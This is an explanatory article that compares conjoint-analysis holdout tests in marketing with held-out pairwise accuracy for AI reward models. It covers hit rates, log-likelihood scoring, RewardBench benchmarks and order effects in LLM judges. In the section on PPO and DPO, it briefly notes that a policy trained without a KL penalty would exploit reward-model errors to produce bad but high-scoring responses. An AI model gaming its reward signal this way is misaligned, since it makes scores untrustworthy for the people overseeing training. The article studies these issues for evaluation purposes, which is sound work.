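# Validating preference models: holdout choice prediction in marketing and held-out pairwise accuracy in AI

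## What are conjoint models and reward models, and what are they used for?

A preference model takes a description of an option and returns a number for how much people like it. Market researchers have built such models since around 1970 to find out which product features matter to buyers, using a survey method called conjoint analysis. AI developers build reward models to score the responses that a language model writes. A conjoint model takes a short list of product features and a reward model takes free text of any length, but the two use nearly the same equation and are usually checked the same way. Researchers hold back some of the choices that people made, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the ones they held back.

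### Conjoint analysis

In a conjoint survey, people respond to descriptions of products. In early versions, they rated or ranked the products. In choice-based conjoint, which *ConjointNet* (2025) describes as perhaps the most common form, they pick one product from a small set.

*Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Analysis Studies*, a help page from the conjoint software company Sawtooth Software, includes a typical question in which respondents imagine that only three credit cards are available and choose one. The table shows three of the cards' features. The numbers in parentheses are invented and represent what a survey might reveal about one respondent.

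| Card | Annual fee | Interest rate | Credit line | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | none (1.6) | 15% (0.0) | $4,000 (0.4) | 2.0 |
| MasterCard | $30 (0.5) | 12% (0.4) | $6,000 (0.6) | 1.5 |
| Discover | $60 (0.0) | 9% (1.0) | $2,000 (0.0) | 1.0 |

Each number in parentheses is a part-worth, the estimated value that a person attaches to one level of one feature. The analyst infers part-worths from the person's repeated choices. Someone who keeps choosing the card without a fee, even at a high interest rate, gets a large part-worth for "none". A card's utility for that person is the sum of the part-worths in its row. They can be added because all the features share one scale, as *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) explains. Analysts often set the part-worth of each feature's lowest level to zero, as here. Part-worths also show trade-offs. For this respondent,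 removing a $30 fee is worth 1.1, nearly twice as much as cutting the interest rate from 12 to 9 percent.

Conjoint analysis is practical because it treats a product's utility as the sum of its part-worths. Green and his co-authors describe a study done for credit-card suppliers with 12 features and 35 levels in total, which could be combined into 186,624 different cards, far too many to ask about. The researchers drew up 64 profiles, enough to estimate the separate effect of every level, and gave each respondent only eight to rate. They could then use the part-worths to compute a utility for any of the other cards. This method assumes that a low interest rate adds the same amount of utility whether the credit line is large or small. *ConjointNet* relaxes that assumption by using a neural network to pick up interactions between features.

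Utilities are not yet predictions. To get from one to the other, most analysts of choice-based surveys use the multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its utility divided by the sum of the exponentials for everything on offer:

P(i) = exp(U(i)) / [exp(U(1)) + exp(U(2)) + … + exp(U(n))]

The predicted probability of choosing the Visa card is exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.5) + exp(1.0)), or 50.6 percent. MasterCard gets 30.7 percent and Discover 18.6 percent. Visa is the most likely choice, but there is still about a one-in-two chance that this person picks a different card.

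The exponentials come from an assumption about the random part of people's choices. Suppose a person's utility for an option is the sum of a part the model captures and a part that looks random to the analyst, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell curve with a longer right tail, this formula gives the exact choice probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out the argument and notes that Gaussian noise would instead give the older Thurstone–Mosteller model. The size of the utilities relative to the random part, which researchers call scale, determines how uneven the predicted choice probabilities are.

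### Reward models

Many requests to a chatbot have no right answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote rhyming couplets about a fish content with its bowl, and the other wrote a looser poem that joked about the three-second memory. A reader can still say which poem they prefer. Reward models are trained on such judgments, each stored as a prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one.

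The model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. It reads the prompt and a response, and the extra layer turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the reward. To link rewards to preferences, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y1 and y2 with rewards r(x, y1) and r(x, y2), the probability that a person prefers the first is

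P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))]

Only the gap between the rewards matters. Add ten to every reward, as Lambert points out, and the predictions stay where they were.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people chose. If the couplets score 2.0 and the looser poem 1.5, the model gives a 62 percent chance that a reader prefers the couplets. The loss is 0.47 if the reader does prefer them and 0.97 if the reader prefers the other poem, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction to the parameters. Over a large collection of comparisons, the rewards come to rank responses roughly as the raters did. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward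 models, lists the judgments of other language models among the usual sources of such rankings.

### One formula, two kinds of model

The example deliberately gives the poems the same scores as the utilities of the first two credit cards. Without Discover in the market, the logit formula gives Visa a probability of exp(2.0) / [exp(2.0) + exp(1.5)], which is also 62 percent. The results match because Bradley–Terry is the logit with two options. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the reward-model formula a binary logit.

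The two fields took the equation from different sources. Green and his co-authors trace choice-based conjoint to a 1974 paper by the econometrician Daniel McFadden, whose logit model marketing researchers soon adopted. Lambert derives the standard reward model from Bradley and Terry. Rawat connects McFadden's logit to one current method of training language models, through later economic models of repeated decisions, but covers only the equation's history and not how either field tests its models.

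The two fields use the formula differently, in ways that affect any test. The first difference is whose preferences the numbers describe. A conjoint analyst usually wants part-worths for each respondent, but a single respondent rarely answers enough questions to supply them. *Getting Started with Conjoint Analysis* (Orme, 2020) works through a study in which each person made 12 choices while the model had 17 feature levels to value. Analysts usually address this with hierarchical Bayes, a statistical technique that estimates everyone's part-worths together and uses the group's data to supplement each person's limited answers. Respondents whose answers are consistent and unlike the average largely keep their own part-worths, while the estimates for erratic respondents move closer to the average.

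A standard reward model has no such layer, so it gives each response one score regardless of who is judging. If 60 percent of raters like the couplets and 40 percent strongly dislike them, the model can only score the couplets modestly higher, much as it would if every rater slightly preferred them. Rawat argues that pooling raters this way applies a hidden rule for combining different people's wishes and does not uncover a neutral "human preference". The score depends on which raters the developers sampled and how the training loss combined their disagreements.

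A conjoint analyst chooses the model's features in advance. A card's color cannot affect its utility if color was not on the list, and every product the model later evaluates consists of levels that respondents saw or values between them. A reward model, by contrast, takes raw text as input and must learn what raters were responding to, which might be accuracy, tone, or just length. It also returns a score for any text, including text quite unlike anything in the comparisons. Rawat's caution applies here too: the data determine differences in reward only for the kinds of responses that people compared.

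A smaller difference is that conjoint surveys often let people reject every product. In Orme's study, respondents chose "none" 12.7 percent of the time, and the model gives that option its own utility, so a product can score lower than buying nothing. Comparisons between two responses usually lack this option, so one response can be preferred even when both are bad.

### What companies do with them

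Managers use conjoint studies to make decisions about products. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes the two standard uses as finding the best product configuration and estimating how sensitive buyers are to price. Marriott used a study with some 50 features to design its Courtyard hotel chain, and New Jersey and New York used one to decide how to set up their electronic toll system, EZ-Pass.

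Analysts use a choice simulator to apply part-worths to business decisions. The simulator holds every respondent's part-worths, and the analyst enters a list of competing products. The program computes each respondent's utilities and choice probabilities, then averages the probabilities across respondents to predict each product's share. Orme's study illustrates the full process with real data, though he disguises the product and the firms. A maker of construction equipment, here called Venezia-Altura, sells a machine for $575 and is considering adding a more precise version at $800. The executives will go ahead only if the company's market share rises by at least five percentage points.

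The survey covered seven brands, three levels of precision, three capacities and four prices. Orme kept 154 of the 201 respondents, after dropping those who answered almost at random or rushed. With the current products in the simulator, Venezia-Altura had a share of 28.1 percent. When he added the new machine, it took 14.2 percent and the old one fell to 23.0, for a total of 37.2. Roughly five of the new machine's 14 points came from the company's own sales and the other nine almost entirely from competitors, which meets the executives' requirement. Because the model has separate part-worths for each person, Orme could also see who would buy the new machine. Its share was 18.8 percent among commercial builders and 8.9 percent among residential ones.

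He warns that simulated shares often do not carry over directly to real markets, and that rivals may release precise machines of their own. He still considers the result a very good opportunity for the company.

Reward models are used to choose among individual responses. In the simplest use, called best-of-n, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Lambert says that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing time on each answer. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, but developers can also train the model on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling.

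More often, the aim is to change the language model itself, called the policy in this setting. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the policy write responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the policy on the stored comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the probabilities the starting model gives them.

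Both methods aim at the same target, which has a brake built in:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rawat explains that the reward model becomes unreliable far from the starting model, so without the penalty the policy would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, producing bad responses with high scores.

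The best possible policy under this target gives each response its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the logit again, now applied to everything the model might write, and it means training can greatly amplify a small difference in reward. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either of the two poems, whose rewards differ by 0.5. With β at 1, the trained policy writes the couplets 62 percent of the time, which matches the readers' predicted preference. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the pull toward the starting model, and the policy writes the couplets 99 percent of the time, even though the readers' predicted preference is still 62 percent.

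Marketers usually check a conjoint model by its hit rate, the fraction of held-out questions in which the product that the model rates highest is the one the person chose. AI developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the fraction of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. In both tests, someone has already picked the options, and the model only has to predict which one people preferred. In use, companies and AI systems rely on the model's scores to choose which products to launch or which responses to show users. A company searching through thousands of possible products for the one with the largest predicted share, or a system keeping the top response out of a hundred, tends to pick options that the model overrates, because overrating an option raises its rank. A good held-out score therefore doesn't guarantee that people will like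 the product a company launches or the responses of the policy a developer trains.

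## How do marketers test a conjoint model on held-out choices?

A holdout task looks like any other question to respondents. In ordinary tasks, survey software varies the products from one respondent to the next so that the sample sees many combinations of features. In a holdout task, the analyst specifies every product in advance and shows everyone the same ones (Orme, *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies*, 2015).

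Suppose 300 people each answer 16 tasks, three of which are holdouts. The analyst estimates each person's part-worths from the other 13 answers and predicts that the person will choose the product with the highest utility in each holdout. If 540 of the 900 predictions are right,

hit rate = correct predictions / held-out answers = 540 / 900 = 60%

A 60 percent hit rate is more impressive when each task has more products, because random guessing is right less often. With two products, guessing gets 50 percent right, so the model has covered only a fifth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. With three products, guessing gets 33 percent and the model has covered two fifths of the distance. With five, guessing gets 20 percent and the model is halfway. For the same reason, *What are holdout choice sets and holdout respondents?*, a help page for Conjointly's survey software, sets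 out different bands for interpreting a hit rate depending on the number of options.

Random guessing is also a weak benchmark. If half the sample picks the same product out of three, predicting that product for everyone scores 50 percent without distinguishing between respondents. If a model scores 60 percent, its individual part-worths have added only ten percentage points.

### Writing the holdout tasks

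Much of Orme's advice is about which products to include in the holdout tasks, because they affect the score so much. He sees no point in a task where everyone agrees on the best product, since nearly any model would predict the answers, even one with most of its part-worths wrong. Equally attractive products are a poor test of predicted shares, because a simulator that ignored the data and split the choices evenly would get the shares right. Individual choices could still be hard to predict, since people may disagree sharply about products that are equally popular overall. For tasks with three products, he suggests aiming for shares of about 50, 30 and 20 percent, which requires some idea of people's preferences before the survey starts.

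Most older designs avoided repeating a feature level within a task, so each brand, for example, appeared only once. This makes some people too easy to predict. Someone who will only carry a Visa picks the one Visa on offer every time, so a model that has learned only this rule gets a perfect score for that person. In real life, the same person would have to choose among several Visa cards based on fees and interest, and the model has no useful part-worths for those features. Orme therefore recommends repeating levels across options, especially for features that people use to rule products out.

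His own credit-card question does this by adding a second Visa, with a $30 fee, 9 percent interest and a $4,000 credit line, to the three cards in the earlier example. With the invented part-worths from that example, the first Visa has a utility of 2.0 and the second 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.9. Knowing that the respondent likes Visa is no longer enough to predict the choice. The model also has to get a close trade-off between fee and interest right, so a correct prediction is harder to make and more informative.

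People also change how they answer as the survey goes on. Orme reports that the first answers are the noisiest, that people rely more on brand early and more on price later, and that they choose "none" more often toward the end. If all the holdouts came last, the test would contain a larger share of price-driven choices than the data used to fit the model. He suggests spacing the holdouts evenly, for example in positions 4, 8 and 12 of a 16-task survey.

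If the ordinary tasks had no "none" option, the holdouts should usually leave it out too, because the model has no utility for it. An analyst who expects distinct groups of buyers can include a clear favorite for each group to test whether the model has found the groups. A holdout can also show the client's current market or a product the client is thinking of launching, so that the answers are useful whatever the model predicts. A very bad prediction can expose a mistake in the survey's programming, several holdouts can identify respondents who answer inconsistently, and repeating a holdout shows how stable the answers are. In ratings-based surveys, holdouts also help set the scale of the utilities.

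Analysts can hold out some of the ordinary choice tasks instead of adding special ones. In the forum thread *Holdout task*, Michiel Bliemer describes estimating the model on a random 80 percent of the choice tasks, testing it on the other 20 percent, and repeating the process about ten times. Every answer can then be used for both estimation and testing, though never in the same round. Conjointly holds out only one task from each of a random half of the respondents. It redraws the held-out tasks whenever someone recalculates the report, so the score can shift slightly for that reason alone. Random holdouts don't lengthen the survey, but the analyst can't control which products appear in the test.

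### The same people or new people

In all these tests, the model predicts new choices by people whose other answers helped build it. A harder test is to predict the choices of people whose answers were not used at all. Chrzan (2015), in *How Many Holdout Tasks for Model Validation?*, explains that holdouts from the same people show how well the model extends to other questions put to this sample, while holdouts from new people show whether it extends to both other questions and other people. The
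 second test is closer to what a company needs when it sells to the public.

Testing on the same people can also make an overfitted model look better than it is. A model is overfitted when it has fitted quirks of its data that won't recur elsewhere. Suppose a respondent gets through a dull survey by always clicking the cheapest product. The model assigns a very large part-worth to low price and predicts that person's held-out answers very well, because the person answered those questions the same way. In a shop, the person might look at the product much more carefully. Orme calls testing on new people the most rigorous method, provided the two groups match as closely as possible on whatever affects their choices. He also counts actual purchases as a test of this kind.

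New people have no part-worths of their own, so when Conjointly holds out respondents (5 percent of the sample, or ten people in a survey of 200), it predicts their choices from the average coefficients of everyone else. Suppose half of all buyers insist on Visa and the other half on MasterCard. A model with individual part-worths would be right nearly every time about people in the survey. But the average coefficients would show no preference between the brands, so predictions for a new person would be no better than chance. Conjointly tells its users that lower scores on held-out respondents are common and need not mean anything is wrong, particularly when tastes vary.

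A low hit rate on new people may thus mean only that people differ. It is fairer to test whether the model predicts what share of them will choose each product, and Orme and Chrzan both test on new people in roughly this way. A model can predict shares well even if it gets many individual choices wrong.

Cost is the main reason companies rarely do any of this. An entirely separate test group could double the sample, and few clients will pay for respondents whose answers only check the model. Orme proposes a compromise for a survey of 600 people with 12 tasks each:

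- Nine tasks are ordinary ones for estimating part-worths. The holdouts go in positions 4, 7 and 10.
- The analyst divides the sample into four blocks of 150 and writes a different set of three holdouts for each block, which makes 12 different holdout tasks in all.
- The analyst estimates part-worths for all 600 people from their nine ordinary answers, and a simulator uses them to predict the choices in each of the 12 holdouts. The 150 people who saw a given holdout supply the observed choices.
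- Once the test is over, the holdout answers go back into the data, and the final model for the client uses all 12 answers from every person.

If all 600 people had seen the same three holdouts, each task would have had 600 answers, but the model would have been tested on only three sets of products. Rotating the holdouts makes the results for each task less precise, but it tests the model on four times as many tasks without making anyone's survey longer.

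Orme admits that this isn't a full test on new people, because the 150 who answer a holdout are also among the 600 whose answers are used to predict it. To avoid this overlap, an analyst can leave out one block at a time, estimate the model on the other 450 people and predict the choices of the missing 150. Repeating this for every block takes four rounds of estimation but no extra respondents. Putting the holdouts back into the final model also carries a small risk. Fixed tasks show the same products to many people, so any peculiar effect of seeing those products together could influence the part-worths.

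### How many holdout tasks does a test need?

Sawtooth's survey software suggests two holdout tasks by default. Orme says two are probably enough only to reveal a major error in collecting or processing the data. Analysts often use holdouts to settle finer questions, such as whether the model should let features interact. They fit the model both ways and keep the version that predicts the holdouts better. Chrzan ran a simulation to measure how often this method picks the right version.

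He created 620 artificial respondents with a realistic variety of tastes by using the estimated utilities of the 620 respondents in a real study of tablet computers. He then added two effects to everyone's utilities. One was an extra liking for the largest memory, 128 gigabytes, so the value of memory no longer rose in a nearly straight line. The other was a bonus for one combination of two features. Each effect was worth 1.0 utility points in the small condition, 2.0 in the medium and 3.0 in the large. For comparison, the average part-worths for price in the original study ran from −4.42 at $499 to 5.95 at $169. He also added random error to the choices, about as much as people show when they answer the same commercial survey question twice.

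Half of the artificial respondents answered ten estimation tasks and 20 holdouts. The other half served as new people and answered only the 20 holdouts. For each effect size, Chrzan fitted two hierarchical Bayes models. The true model included terms for both added effects, while the misspecified one assumed that the effect of memory on value was linear and that there were no interactions.

The true model predicted better on about 68 percent of the holdouts when the effects were large, 65 percent when they were medium, and half when they were small. An analyst with only a few holdouts could therefore draw an unlucky set and validate the wrong model. To find out how often this happens, Chrzan repeatedly drew sets of different sizes from the 20 holdouts and compared the models on each set. He used hit rates for the same people and mean squared error (the average squared gap between predictions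 and observations) for new people. The table gives the percentage of draws in which the true model predicted better.

| Test | Effect | 2 holdouts | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, higher hit rate | Small | 50 | 57 | 62 | 63 | 68 |
| | Medium | 76 | 87 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| | Large | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same people, significantly higher | Medium | 15 | 31 | 42 | 51 | 55 |
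| | Large | 37 | 63 | 76 | 94 | 96 |
| New people, smaller error | Medium | 71 | 80 | 87 | 97 | 100 |
| | Large | 74 | 83 | 94 | 97 | 100 |
| New people, significantly better | Medium | 16 | 44 | 59 | 88 | 92 |
| | Large | 25 | 65 | 81 | 95 | 99 |

For medium effects, the true model had the higher hit rate in 76 percent of draws with two holdouts and 97 percent with fifteen. For small effects, it did so in 50 and 63 percent of draws, so two holdouts were no better than chance at identifying the true model and fifteen were only slightly better. The table omits small effects in the other three tests because neither model had an advantage there.

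The results look much weaker when Chrzan tests whether the lead is statistically significant, meaning too large to explain easily by chance in which respondents took part. With two holdouts and medium effects, the true model leads in three draws out of four, but significantly in fewer than one in six. Even with fifteen holdouts, the difference in hit rate is significant in only about half the draws. An analyst who keeps the better-scoring model will usually be right, but that one survey often won't provide good evidence for the choice.

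Orme's rule of thumb, based on the simulation, is that about five holdouts are often enough when two models differ moderately or greatly, and perhaps 15 or more when they differ little. The figure for small differences seems too optimistic, since Chrzan himself concludes that no practical number of holdouts could reliably identify the true model in that case. This doesn't trouble him much, because an effect that small hardly changes the simulator's accuracy.

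That reassurance holds for accuracy averaged over randomly built tasks. The misspecified model's errors are concentrated in products with the largest memory or the special combination, and a company deciding whether to launch a 128-gigabyte tablet would care about exactly those products. Chrzan points out that the effects that matter to managers may well be smaller than his medium ones. He also notes that analysts who know beforehand which effects matter can write holdouts to reveal them, which should take fewer tasks than random ones. The test probably looks easier than it is because every artificial respondent had the same added effects. Real people would vary, and some would screen products by brand or price in ways that neither model describes.

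### What a hit rate leaves out

With medium effects and fifteen holdouts, the true model won by a statistically significant margin in 88 percent of draws on new people and 51 percent on the same people. Chrzan changed the measure as well as the people, so we can't attribute the gap to the new people alone. The test on the same people compared hit rates, which differ between two models only if the models disagree about which product comes first. If both rank the same Visa card first, they get the same hits and misses, even if one gives it 35 percent and the other 90.

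The four-card example shows how much information a hit rate discards. The logit formula gives the first Visa a 34.7 percent probability of being chosen, the second Visa 31.4 percent, MasterCard 21.1 percent and Discover 12.8 percent. To compute a hit rate, the analyst simply predicts that the person will choose the first Visa. If the person picks the second Visa, the prediction counts as a miss, just as it would if they had picked Discover, even though the model rated the two Visas almost equally likely.

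Political scientists call the same statistic "percentage correctly predicted", and Herron (1999) objects to it on related grounds in *Postestimation Uncertainty in Limited Dependent Variable Models*. A fitted probability doesn't imply a particular outcome until the researcher adds a rule for converting it. The probability is also uncertain, because it comes from estimated coefficients. A slightly different sample could give the second Visa a utility of 2.1 and reverse the prediction. Herron argues that researchers who report the percentage alone make their results look more precise than they are. For fitted probabilities, he recommends drawing the coefficients thousands of times from the range of values that the data support, recomputing the probability each time, and reporting the spread of the results.

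The held-out answers also add uncertainty. A hit rate of 60 percent on one task with 150 respondents has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 52 to 68 percent, even if the part-worths are exactly right.

Several other scores use the probabilities directly. *validateHOT*, a free software package for analyzing holdout tasks (Schramm and Lichters, 2025), has functions for both hit rate and mean hit probability, which is the average probability that the model gave to the options people actually chose. A choice of the second Visa would count as 31.4 percent in that average, but as zero in the hit rate. Log-likelihood uses the same probabilities but takes the logarithm of each before averaging. Developers minimize the negative of this score as the loss when they train a reward model.

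These two scores can rank models differently. Suppose people choose the more popular option 60 percent of the time in a long series of two-option tasks. Three models all predict that option but assign it different probabilities.

| Probability given to the popular option | Hit rate | Mean hit probability | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 50.2% | −0.689 |
| 60% (correct) | 60% | 52.0% | −0.673 |
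| 95% | 60% | 59.0% | −1.229 |

Hit rate doesn't distinguish between the three models. Mean hit probability ranks the most overconfident one first, and a model that assigned a probability of 1 to each of its predicted choices would score even higher. Log-likelihood ranks the correct model first, because on average no other set of probabilities can score higher than the true ones. An analyst who wants trustworthy probabilities has good reason to prefer log-likelihood, although its values are harder to explain to a client.

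Two conversions make log-likelihoods easier to read. The likelihood ratio index is one minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to a baseline model's, so it is zero when the model does no better than the baseline and one when it predicts perfectly. Against a baseline of even odds, the correct model in the table scores only 0.03 because the choices themselves are close to a coin toss. Root likelihood (RLH) is the exponential of the average log-likelihood, which converts it back into a probability. The three models have RLHs of 0.502, 0.510 and 0.293, compared with 0.5 for even odds.

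A high RLH is good evidence that a model predicts well only if it is calculated on held-out answers. Sawtooth Software's *With HB, the Goal Is NOT to Maximize Individual-Level Fit (RLH)* describes a check on a real survey with 12 tasks per person. The analysts held out two random tasks from each person and estimated the model on the other ten. They varied how much weight hierarchical Bayes gave each person's own answers relative to the group's pattern, then compared the RLH on the ten tasks with the hit rate on the two. A model can always fit a person's answers more closely by treating their mistakes as preferences, but that doesn't help predict their next answer.

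At the other extreme, one surprising choice can ruin a model's log-likelihood score, because the logarithm of a probability heads toward minus infinity as the probability nears zero. A choice to which the model gave one chance in 10,000 lowers the score by 9.2 points, as much as 13 choices predicted at even odds. The marketing scholar John Hauser raised this problem in 1978, in *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models*, as a reason that analysts did not rely on such tests alone. His approach measures how much information the products' features provide about the choice. *Testing Predicted Choices Against Observations in Probabilistic Discrete-Choice Models*, a later paper in *Marketing Science*, presents a formal test for comparing predicted with observed choices. The test performed well in simulations.

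Even a good score may barely reflect an error that matters to a manager. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a statistics blog post, describes an example that Wang and Gelman published in 2014. In one group of voters, 40 percent are Democrats. One model estimates 41 percent and another 44, which is a meaningful difference in politics, but their expected log-likelihoods differ by only about 0.003 per voter. That gap would need roughly 1,500 answers to reach twice its standard error. Each holdout task in Orme's rotating design gets 150 answers, and the construction-equipment maker in the earlier example based its decision on five points of market share.

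## How is a reward model scored on held-out comparisons?

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. It is the hit rate for a choice between two options. These five pairs are invented.

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem about a goldfish | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | yes |
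| Summary of a news story | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 | yes |
| Fix for a software bug | 3.1 | −0.9 | +4.0 | yes |
| Question about taxes | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1 | no |
| Email to a landlord | −0.5 | 2.5 | −3.0 | no |

pairwise accuracy = correct comparisons / all comparisons = 3 / 5 = 60%

The model misranked the tax answers by a small margin and the emails by a large one, but both errors count equally. Scores are compared only within the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that the bug fix scored higher than the poem.

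A model that rates responses in whole numbers will often give both responses in a pair the same score, and the treatment of these ties can change a ranking. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), which compares nine reward models for video, VisionReward tied on 21 percent of pairs. It ranks seventh if ties count as errors and second if they are excluded. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the more lenient rule, excluding ties, in its main results for image generation.

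### Held-out splits and benchmarks

The easiest way to get test comparisons is to set aside part of the training data. A good score on this held-out split shows that what the model learned carries over to new comparisons of the same kind and isn't just memorized. But both parts of the data come from the same raters and similar prompts, so they share the same quirks. If the raters tended to pick longer answers, a model that mostly measures length would do well on both. Each developer also has a different split, so the scores can't be used to rank models from different developers.

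A benchmark is a fixed, usually public set of comparisons from other sources. Models can be ranked directly on it, and it shows whether a model works on unfamiliar prompts and writers. But developers can tune their models to it. Malik and colleagues mention one popular training set whose makers selected 80,000 preferences to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. Most older benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished language models. If a reward model's score predicts results on those tests, the shared prompts may be part of the reason.

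### Where the right answers come from

Some benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it agrees with people's votes. Preference Proxy Evaluations, for example, includes 16,038 pairs on which people voted. Because people disagree, even a perfect model of average taste would score below 100 percent on these pairs.

Other benchmarks pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, often for math or programming questions where someone can check the result. *FastGuide* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes both answers from the same language model, so writing style should reveal less about which one is correct. On these benchmarks, an accurate reward model scores the correct answer higher, whether or not readers would prefer it.

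A third method is to damage a good response on purpose. *IsoVRBench*, for example, shuffles or freezes frames in a video and treats the original as the better one. The label is easy to produce and almost certainly right, but the score only shows whether the model can detect that kind of damage. Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. When Malik and colleagues tried different ways of building factual questions, reward models were least accurate when all the wrong answers contained mistakes that language models had made unprompted.

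In RM-Bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, the rejected response contains a small but decisive planted error. Each response comes in three styles, which gives nine pairs per prompt, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) explains. The correct response is the more polished one in the easy pairs and the less polished one in the hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model at 88.9 percent accuracy on the easy pairs but only 42.1 percent on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The model seems to rely heavily on polish, which an average over all the pairs would mostly hide.

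The ranking of two models can reverse from one benchmark to another because benchmarks define accuracy differently. In results that Wang, He and colleagues (2026) collected for *Diffusion Reward Models*, the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B beats GPT-4o by 76.7 to 64.9 on RewardBench 2. The labels in that benchmark come mostly from checks of correctness, safety and relevance. On human votes, GPT-4o gets 67.7 percent and QRM gets 52.3, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

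### The first RewardBench

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, released *RewardBench* in 2024, when there were few public tests of reward models. The benchmark has about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The researchers wanted the preferences to have subtle but verifiable reasons, such as a bug or a false statement.

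Reward models soon scored close to the maximum. A table in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists eight models that score between 90 and 94 percent, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists one at 95.0. The top two models in the first table are half a point apart. With about 3,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the benchmark can barely distinguish them. Starling-RM-34B, which ranked first when Ai2 launched the benchmark, scored only 45.5 on the benchmark's successor.

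### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that real users asked chatbots. The researchers also checked the prompts against 20 common tests of language models and found no overlap. The last column gives the highest score in each domain among the leading models in the 2025 paper.

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers decided what was right | Best score |
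|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate | 82.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 55.3 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among models' answers, then a check by hand | 81.1 |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied written rules on when to refuse; people checked half | 96.9 |
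| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answered a slightly altered prompt | 97.6 |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote the questions and checked the answers by hand | 88.3 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt about precise instructions counts three times as much as one about focus. The best overall score in the paper was 77.2.

Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. The model gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The score of one of Skywork's smaller models fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

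Part of that drop comes from the format. If the comparisons were independent, a model that gets 93.1 percent of them right would rank the correct response above all three wrong ones 0.931³ = 80.7 percent of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a model that underrates the correct response is likely to score several wrong ones above it. Errors then cluster on fewer prompts, which leaves more prompts with no errors. The format therefore probably accounts for at most 12 of the 20 points, and harder material for the rest.

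The ties domain tests whether a model gives equally good answers similar scores while still scoring them above wrong answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Suppose a model scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. It passes the first part of the test because both right answers outscore the wrong one, and the second because the 1.6-point gap between "green" and "brown" is larger than the 0.4-point gap between "red" and "green". If "red" scored 5.0 and "green" 1.5, the model would still pass the first part but fail the second, because the gap between "red" and "green" would be 3.5 points and the gap between "green" and "brown" only 0.5. This is the only domain in which the size of the gaps affects the score.

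The other five domains resemble a conjoint task with four products, in that the model predicts one choice and the result is a hit rate. But while Orme tells marketers to avoid tasks with an obvious best product, Malik and colleagues need options on which careful judges would agree, because no survey respondents supply the answer. They make the task difficult by using errors that models tend to miss. For precise instructions, they also take all four responses from the same language model, so that a well-written response that breaks the rule doesn't compete with a poor one that follows it.

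### When the order of the responses matters

A standard reward model scores each response separately, so their order doesn't affect the scores. Many developers now use a language model as a judge instead, showing it both responses and asking which is better. The judge's choice often changes when the responses swap places.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with known correct answers. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 32 to 50 percent of the verdicts. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 could be just as unstable in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where it changed its verdict on as many as 53 percent of pairs when it had to pick a winner. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI changed their preference on only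 11.7 to 20 percent of pairs.

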